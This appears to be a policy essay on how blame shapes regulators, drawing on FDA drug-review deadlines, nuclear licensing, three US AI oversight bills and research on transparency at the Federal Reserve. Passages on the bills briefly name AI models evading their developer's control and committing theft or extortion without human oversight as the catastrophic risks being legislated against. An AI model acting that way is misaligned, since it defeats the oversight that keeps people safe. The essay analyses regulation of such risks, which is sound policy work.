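
### Deadlines that don't approve anything

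A legislature can also set a deadline without making approval automatic. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to work toward acting on 90% of ordinary applications within 12 months (later 10) and 90% of urgent ones within six. If it kept missing these targets, it would have trouble persuading Congress to renew the fees.

The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The deadlines may not explain most of this drop, because the fees also paid for hundreds of extra staff. Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues concluded in *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003) that staff numbers mattered more than where the funding for staff came from.

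Carpenter then looked at what deadlines did to the quality of decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), he, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. Approvals had bunched up just before the deadlines, and those drugs later had more problems:

| Later problem | Odds compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
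|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems, so the true effect could be small or very large. Drugs that are difficult to review might also take longer and so be approved near the deadline. However, the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which would probably also be difficult to review.

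FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that, after correcting them, they found no statistically significant relationship. Carpenter and his colleagues made corrections and maintained that their main finding held. In 2012 he and three other researchers published a longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. This is reasonable evidence that some reviewers rushed, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much harm the rushing did.

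The studies counted safety problems in drugs that reached patients, so they could detect only rushed approvals. A reviewer can also meet a deadline by telling the company that its evidence is inadequate, and if the drug was good, that mistake leaves no safety problems to count. A deadline by itself penalises lateness whether the decision is yes or no, so it doesn't correct lopsided blame. It can even make needless refusals more common if officials who run out of time find a refusal easier to defend.

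### Faster nuclear licensing

The United States has added deadlines to nuclear regulation but kept its old default, under which nobody can build or run a commercial power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), however long the review takes. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission so that it would license reactors efficiently and not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. The law also reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors and set a 25-month limit on reviews of some applications at existing nuclear sites.

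President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks without regard for the harm its caution caused. It called for a final decision within 18 months on new reactors and within a year on keeping an existing reactor running. A cap on the hourly fees the NRC can charge an applicant means the agency loses money when it is late, but the applicant still doesn't get a licence.

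Decisions have been faster so far. NRC staff had planned to spend 27 months reviewing TerraPower's application to build an advanced reactor in Wyoming, but finished their safety evaluation in about 18. The commission authorised construction in March 2026. TerraPower still needs a licence to operate the reactor, which it doesn't expect to run until around 2030, so nobody can yet tell whether the faster review missed anything. The application was also well advanced before Trump's order, so the order can't be the only reason for the speed.

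The main worry is that commissioners now have a different fear, which is losing their jobs. Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The following month, E&E News reported that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency had told the NRC's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense departments had already tested. If commissioners think they could lose their jobs for refusing a reactor, b rises whether or not the public would lose anything. An oversight body for AI could have the same problem, because a deadline can't make a decision fair if the person who set it can also dismiss officials for decisions that person dislikes.

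### Three proposals for AI

None of the AI proposals before Congress copies the FDA's or the NRC's default. In all three, a model can go on sale if the government does nothing:

| | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National Security Agency (NSA), under Commerce Department rules | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
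| How long | 30 days, with one 30-day extension | No waiting period; restrictions last 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No waiting period |
| What silence means | Developer can release the model | Developer can release the model, and any restriction lapses | Developer can release the model |
| Who must do or prove what | Developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations | Secretary must show adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce must convince a judge of an imminent catastrophic risk |

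The American AI Security Act is the only one of the three that would require a government review before a model's release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a model, along with details of its training and safety tests, before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

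The full 60 days would take up 13–20% of the 10–15 months for which a model often stays current. That is a substantial delay, but a developer could at least plan for it. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reported that an earlier draft of the June executive order set a voluntary access period of up to 90 days, which the White House cut to 30.

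An NSA official who fears blame would still have ways to avoid a decision. Since release generally depends on carrying out the agency's recommendations, the official could recommend so many changes that the developer gives up or spends months complying. The official could also declare the submission incomplete, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. Kelsey was right, but an official with worse judgement could use the same method. The Commerce Department's rules would therefore need to define when the review period starts and which recommendations can hold up a release. If every substantial modification needs its own review, the agency would also need far more testers than it would for new models alone.

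The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, has no approval step. The largest developers would have to hire licensed private evaluators. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then issue an emergency order.

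The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would usually get a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and rule. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding, which would last 90 days, and a new one for each renewal. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

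These expiry dates are the bill's main protection against over-caution. In most systems, an official who has restricted a product can leave the restriction in place by doing nothing. Under the bill, the official would have to justify it again after 45 days and then every 90 days. But if the Secretary expected more blame for letting an order lapse than for renewing it, renewals could become routine.

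The bill's protections would be weaker for short restrictions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for less than three weeks in June, well within the time one provisional order could last. Except on constitutional grounds, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one.

Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and only the federal district court in Washington could order it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A suspension would require a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same thresholds for deaths and damage but covers more types of danger, including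 chemical and nuclear weapons and theft or extortion by a model acting without human oversight.

None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and perhaps a full House vote in December. By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The American AI Security Act is before two House committees. Nobody has introduced Anthropic's draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described in November as early and private. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends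 in early January. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will then decide which bills move forward.

### How much the government should have to prove

Safety advocates strongly criticised Anthropic's draft after Politico published it in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. A judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The case would still cover that harm, because the department would have to prove a catastrophic risk to win. But if the draft lists the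 harm from only one kind of mistake, a judge may give that harm more weight.

The FRONTIER Act would place a lighter burden on the government than Anthropic's draft. The Secretary would need "adequate evidence" at the hearing, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If the evidence could reasonably support either conclusion, the Secretary would usually win. Under Anthropic's draft, the result would depend on which conclusion the judge found more convincing.

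A high burden of proof is dangerous when the possible harm is much larger than the benefit. In the earlier example, officials should block any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a judge required proof that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, one with a 30% chance would stay on sale, even though releasing it would lose 2.0 on average. Both proposals partly avoid this problem because the government has to prove that there is a risk, not that a catastrophe will probably happen. However, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the reported terms of Anthropic's draft give a probability, so a sceptical judge could still require a very high one. The word "imminent" is a further obstacle because a model might be able to help make a biological weapon for a year before anyone tries to use it that way.

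Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) pointed out that under Anthropic's draft, the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that was useful mainly for fraud. Victims could still sue, since the draft preserves state liability law, but only after they had been harmed. Fathom (2026), a non-profit, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants it to let the government make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

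The case for a high burden is that officials may abuse a low one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable". He pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit emergency powers if they didn't trust the president, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily misuse them. This concern is realistic, given that the government banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced two of its models offline in June. In a letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office, a group of senators supported serious action on AI risks but warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions". Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in making its products hard to block.

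A court could reduce the effect of blame, because federal judges have life tenure and don't run the agency that critics would attack after a disaster. But an official must first decide to go to court. The company would publicize a failed case, while hardly anyone would hear about a case the department decided not to bring. As in Leaver's model of electricity regulators, officials who were unsure of their judgement would have a reason to leave the company alone.

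American merger law has a similar structure. The largest companies must notify the government before they merge and then wait, usually for 30 days. If officials don't object or ask for more information, the companies can go ahead, and officials who want to stop them generally have to persuade a judge. Companies often abandon a merger as soon as the government sues because they can't wait for the verdict. A suspended AI model would lose value even faster, so the Commerce Department might get its way just by threatening to sue. The comparison fails, though, if the model stays on sale while the judge decides, because a court can break up merged companies but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

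Anthropic has promised to rewrite the clause in its draft bill that overrides state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, defended the power to block models in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the aim was to let the Commerce Department use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a court block a model with dangerous abilities and insufficient safeguards.

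Legislators can set different burdens of proof for short and long restrictions. A 45-day restriction forfeits about an eighth of the benefit of a model that stays current for a year. If officials could reliably find out within that time whether the model was dangerous, restricting it would be worthwhile at any chance of danger above about 1.4%, compared with 10% for a permanent ban. So the government should need only modest evidence for a short restriction and much stronger evidence for a long one. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by requiring a preliminary judgement for the first 45 days and a full finding after that. But the same Secretary makes both decisions, and so has an earlier decision to defend when making the second. A bill could instead let officials impose a short restriction themselves and require a judge's approval to extend it.

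### Releasing a model to vetted users

Officials can also let some people use a model while they decide about everyone else. Rasser wanted some middle option after the June restrictions, as the title of his essay indicates: *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would allow one, since an emergency order could apply only to particular groups of people, uses or means of access.

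Suppose releasing a model only to vetted hospitals and security teams would produce 30% of the benefit of releasing it to everyone, but only 2% of the harm if the model is dangerous. With the earlier numbers (B = 1, H = 9) and a 20% chance of danger, releasing the model to everyone would lose 1.0 on average, refusing it would gain nothing, and releasing it only to the vetted group would gain about 0.2. If later tests brought the chance of danger below about 7%, releasing the model to everyone would be better.

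An official who fears blame might never take that last step. With b at 0.1, the official would open the model to everyone only if the chance of danger was below about 0.8%. The vetted group probably includes the most influential customers, who have little reason to complain on behalf of everyone else once they have access. They may even prefer to keep the model from their competitors. If their silence reduced b to 0.02, the threshold would fall to about 0.16%. The cautious first stage would then become a permanent refusal for the general public, without any official announcing one. The regulator in Malladi's model of partial approval also has no reason to go further.

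Drone regulation shows how long an interim arrangement can last. Since 2016, an American company that wanted to fly a small commercial drone beyond its pilot's sight has generally needed a waiver from the FAA. The agency didn't propose a general rule for such flights until August 2025, nine years later. Caution may have been justified for some of that time, because drones can hit aircraft.

Staged releases can also end quickly. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages, from the smallest version in February to the full model in November, and reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Its preview of GPT-5.6 in 2026 lasted two weeks. But OpenAI wanted to release both models and bore much of the loss from waiting. An official who controlled the next stage would not have the same reason to hurry.

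A stage is also useful only if officials learn something from it about the remaining risk. Releasing a model to vetted hospitals can show whether it is useful and whether its safeguards block too many harmless requests, but is unlikely to show how criminals would attack those safeguards, because the vetting is meant to keep criminals out. Officials could pay hackers to attack the model during the limited release, or widen access in steps and watch for misuse after each one. The second option works only while the model stays on the developer's servers, because officials can't return to an earlier stage once people have downloaded it.

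An expiry date would make it harder for a limited release to become permanent. For example, a law could make a model available to everyone after 60 days unless officials gave written reasons for another 30, named the test they were waiting for, and stated which result would end the restriction. Officials could still keep a dangerous model from the public, but they would have to decide to do so each time the restriction was due to expire.

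## Transparency rules

If officials must give written reasons for keeping a restriction, those reasons put pressure on them only if somebody else can read them. An oversight body could publish six kinds of information about its decisions on AI models:

- the standard it applies, such as how good at hacking a model must be before officials restrict it
- the evidence, such as test results
- its reasons
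- how each official voted, or what each one advised
- how long the decision took
- a count of its mistakes of both kinds

If an oversight body publishes the standard it uses to make decisions, officials can cite that standard after a disaster. Publishing how long each decision took exposes delay, which is the harm from refusals that is easiest to measure. If the body publishes individual votes, critics can see exactly whom to blame.

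The public will hear about a disaster even if officials publish nothing, but the best evidence that officials blocked a safe model may be a test result in their own files. Secrecy therefore lowers b, the blame for lost benefits, more than it lowers a, the blame for harm. With the earlier numbers, cutting b from 0.1 to 0.05 would lower the chance of danger that an official accepts from about 1.1% to 0.55%.

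This seems to be an argument for publishing everything. But officials who know they are being watched may also make worse decisions.

### Why watching an expert can backfire

Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2002; final version 2005) models an expert who makes a decision for the public and wants to look skilled. The public may see the decision, its consequences, or both. In the model, seeing the consequences helps the public, but seeing the decision as well can leave the public worse off.

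Prat's main example can be turned into one about AI. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and half of all officials are skilled. Skilled officials always notice a dangerous model, but with a safe model they are no better than a coin toss. Unskilled officials are no better than a coin toss with any model. If all officials followed their own evidence, and the public saw each decision and later learned whether the model was dangerous, it would put the chance that an official is skilled at:

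| Decision | Model was dangerous | Model was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 67% | 50% |
| Approved | 0% | 50% |

Refusing a model never looks worse than approving it, and it looks much better if the model is dangerous. An official whose evidence suggests that a model is safe will therefore still want to refuse it. As a result, officials all make the same decision whatever their evidence, and they are right half the time.

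Now suppose the public learns only whether the decision turned out to be right. It would put the chance that an official is skilled at 60% after a right decision and 33% after a wrong one. (Prat's working paper gives 40% for the second figure, which doesn't follow from its assumptions.) Officials now look most skilled when they are right, so they follow their evidence and make the right decision 62.5% of the time. The public also learns something about who is skilled, which is impossible when everyone makes the same decision.

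Officials here are drawn towards refusal only because spotting a danger shows skill, not because they fear blame. If they showed skill by recognising that an alarming test result was harmless, they would be drawn towards approval.

In the model, publishing decisions does no harm if both decisions are reasonably good signs of skill, which in the example means that skilled officials correctly recognise at least 75% of safe models. Publishing then helps the public, because people learn more about who is skilled and officials still follow their evidence. Officials who know their own ability also conform less. If they know it perfectly, the skilled ones follow their evidence, while the unskilled ones still make the impressive decision more than nine times in ten. But if they have only a vague idea of their ability, they all conform as before.

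Publishing decisions is also safer when people are more likely to learn the consequences, because an official who ignores the evidence to make an impressive decision then risks being proved wrong. In the model, publishing the decision always produces conformity if nobody ever learns the consequences. This is worrying for AI oversight, because people rarely find out whether a refused AI system would have been safe.

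An oversight body can keep private what each official advised, but not whether it approved a model, since anyone can see whether the model is on sale. Prat's argument therefore applies mainly to votes and internal advice, which he concluded should stay private until the consequences are visible. He noted that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, releases working papers only after officials have carried out the decision.

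### When US interest-rate setters learned that they were on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provided an unusually good test of these ideas. Its 19 members include the Federal Reserve's governors in Washington and the presidents of its regional banks. Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members thought the tapes were later erased. In October 1993 most of them discovered that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members expected the same for future ones. The Fed's chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

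In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared what members said in the four years before and after the discovery. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used software to sort the language into 40 topics. They also separated the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, from the discussion of interest rates, in which members have to react to the chair's proposal.

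In the discussion of interest rates, the average member used 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members were reading out longer speeches and debating less. These averages could reflect other changes, such as a different economy or the Fed's decision to start lightly editing the transcripts. The researchers therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to make, so publicity should affect them more. The table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a share of the average before 1993:

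| Discussion | Measure | Extra change among newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Numbers mentioned | +48% |
| Economy | Share of time spent on data | +24% |
| Interest rates | Questions asked | −52% |
| Interest rates | Separate statements | −34% |
| Interest rates | Estimated chance of not disagreeing with the chair | +3.5% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy and a narrower range when discussing interest rates. They seem to have prepared more thoroughly and then avoided standing out.

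To compare the benefit of better preparation with the harm from conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how much others later talked about the topics each member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2–12%, depending on the measure. The researchers concluded that the benefit probably outweighed the harm, but they did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved, and influence over discussion is a rough guide to the quality of a decision.

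The evidence of better preparation also has a weakness. When the researchers pretended that the change had happened in October 1990, newcomers' extra use of numbers in discussing the economy appeared to rise by 47.5%, almost exactly the 48% found after the real change. This false result may be noise, because it was not statistically significant and the other measures of preparation showed no similar pattern, but it makes the 48% figure less convincing.

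An earlier study, *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008), looked only for harm. It used transcripts to record whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal. In a draft, Meade and Stasavage (2004) reported that members became less willing to disagree after 1993, about both current interest rates and the likely direction of future ones. This study compared averages before and after the change, so it is more open to other explanations. When Hansen and colleagues used the same record in their comparison of newcomers and veterans, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Both studies suggest that publicity discouraged disagreement, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

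### Debates that move out of the room

Committee members whose discussions will be published may move their arguments elsewhere. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models a committee of three experts who want to look competent. If the committee must publish a transcript, its members settle their differences in a pre-meeting and then present a united front. When some members miss the pre-meeting, the committee decides with less information than it would have had if the formal meeting had been private. The paper reports that the Fed's record after 1993 is broadly consistent with this.

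Greenspan visited the other governors individually before meetings. But when Hansen and colleagues looked only at the regional presidents, who worked in other cities, the main results became stronger. Private talks with Greenspan therefore don't explain the changes the researchers found.

Private meetings can also distort decisions. In Swank and colleagues' model, a committee's three members start out sceptical of a change. If they vote for it, outsiders infer that all three saw good evidence, and this agreement makes them look competent. A committee that cares enough about its image will therefore sometimes vote for the change when only two members saw good evidence, although the public would be better off if it waited for all three.

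Published reasons may also be false. *Transparency is Surveillance*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, develops Onora O'Neill's argument that experts who must explain themselves to the public will hide their actual reasons and invent others. An official might refuse to approve an AI model because of a subtle pattern in its behaviour, but cite a failed test because journalists will understand it. Judging officials by how they decided would then reward those who give convincing reasons, even if the reasons are false.

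### The FDA's refusal letters

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. It now publishes these letters, but it long treated them as confidential, so the public depended on what companies chose to reveal. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues, then at the FDA, compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned only 14% of the points in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one press release mentioned this.

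In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. That September it added 89 more, about applications that were pending or withdrawn, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets from the letters before publishing them.

There is little evidence so far that publishing the letters has changed the FDA's decisions. The FDA also lost thousands of staff in 2025, so it would be hard to attribute a change in its refusal rate to the letters. A fair test would measure whether reviewers had become less likely to demand evidence that could not change their minds, which is much harder than counting refusals.

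The letters make refusals visible but don't show how much harm the refusals do. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working and would prevent 100 deaths a year if it did. Delaying it a year for another trial would lead to 50 more deaths on average. The trial may be worth it, but readers can't judge that from a list of the application's faults. Economists would have to estimate the harm separately, or the FDA would have to publish its own estimate with the letter. Such estimates would raise b.

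Publishing the reasons could also lower b. A company can tell investors that a regulator blocked its drug over a technicality, but not if anyone can read that patients died in the trial. Published reasons would protect officials who refuse a product for good reasons and expose those who refuse one for bad reasons. They would also weaken the advantage that companies have in Leaver's model of electricity regulators, where companies publicise only the mistakes that hurt them.

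The 2025 letters also show that wrongful refusals are hard to count. Every drug in the first batch eventually won approval, but the FDA may still have been right to turn it down at first, because the company may have repaired a contaminated factory or run a better trial in the meantime.

### The unpublished White House framework

The US government has become more secretive about testing AI models. By the August 1 deadline, the White House had finished the voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026, but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and the thresholds for deciding which models count are classified, but the framework itself is not. Axios quoted an official as saying that the framework would not necessarily be made public just because it was unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila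 okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on a draft of the White House's AI framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those companies and Meta had not seen the details of the final version shortly before officials were due to brief them on August 4. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, but it was still unpublished in early November. CBS News (2026) reported that the government had no duty to publish test results or name the companies taking part.

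According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), has also stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings, though the article gave no example. Others thought that closer ties might bring the centre more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

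There are good security reasons for keeping some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test could train its model to pass. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. A list of thresholds might show a foreign government which attacks would get past American agencies. Prat distinguishes this kind of secrecy, which keeps information from third parties who would misuse it, from the kind in his model.

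These reasons are much stronger for the tests than for the framework. Teachers can publish a syllabus without handing out the exam. OpenAI has published its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and AISI has published its Zero Energy results, without giving instructions for an attack. The White House has not explained why it can't publish even the unclassified part.

Developers need to read the framework even though it is voluntary, because they can't sensibly decide whether to take part in a scheme they haven't seen. They know from the Fable 5 case that the government can use export controls instead. The secrecy also favours the companies that were briefed, since they can design their next models with the rules in mind.

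Secrecy also makes over-caution harder to detect. Outsiders need a standard to tell whether officials treated two similar models differently, and dates to measure delays. The centre's silence also keeps them from seeing reassuring results, which could show that a restriction was no longer necessary.

### What to publish and when

The following rule would fit this evidence. Some of it rests on research, but much of it is inference from the way blame works:

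| Information | When to publish it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for restricting a model | Before applying it | Inference |
| Date each review starts and ends | Immediately | Inference |
| Body's reasons and main test results | Within about a month | Mostly inference; the FDA's letters show that it is practical |
| Count of both kinds of mistake | Every year | Inference |
| Each official's vote and written advice | After several years | Prat's model and the Federal Reserve studies |
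| Open discussion among officials | Last, if at all | Federal Reserve studies |
| Details that would help an attacker | Only to reviewers with security clearance | Inference |

Prat's argument implies that an oversight body should not publish its reasons for a decision until people can see the consequences. After a refusal, that might mean never publishing the reasons. Publishing them in the body's name, without saying who argued for what, should reduce the pressure on each official to look clever, but nobody has tested this on an AI oversight body.

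A long delay before publication doesn't remove the pressure to conform. The Federal Reserve's members changed their behaviour even though their words wouldn't be published for five years. Which part of the debate officials publish may matter more than the delay. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee meets for two days, and its members tend to argue freely on the first and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank promised to publish transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues thought this would encourage careful preparation without discouraging debate. An AI oversight body could similarly have each official write an assessment before the discussion, and eventually publish only the assessments.

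The yearly count would need careful definitions. For wrongful approvals, the body could count models that it later restricted because of a danger it should have found. For wrongful refusals, it could count restrictions that it lifted without finding any danger or requiring any change to the model. It would have to list separately the restrictions it lifted after a developer fixed a fault. The count would miss safe models that stayed restricted, so the body could be overcautious even if it reported few wrongful refusals.

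When an oversight body withholds hazardous details from the public, reviewers with security clearance would read them and publish a short statement on whether the evidence supported the body's stated reasons. These reviewers must be independent of the officials who made the decision, and could work for an inspector general or a congressional committee. They should also check how much the body withholds, because an official can hide a mistake by calling the evidence dangerous.

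Under this rule, the government would have published a standard before it restricted Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and would have published its reasons by about mid-July. Reviewers could have checked Anthropic's claim about other public models against the government's private evidence. They could then have announced whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models left on sale, without revealing how the jailbreak worked.
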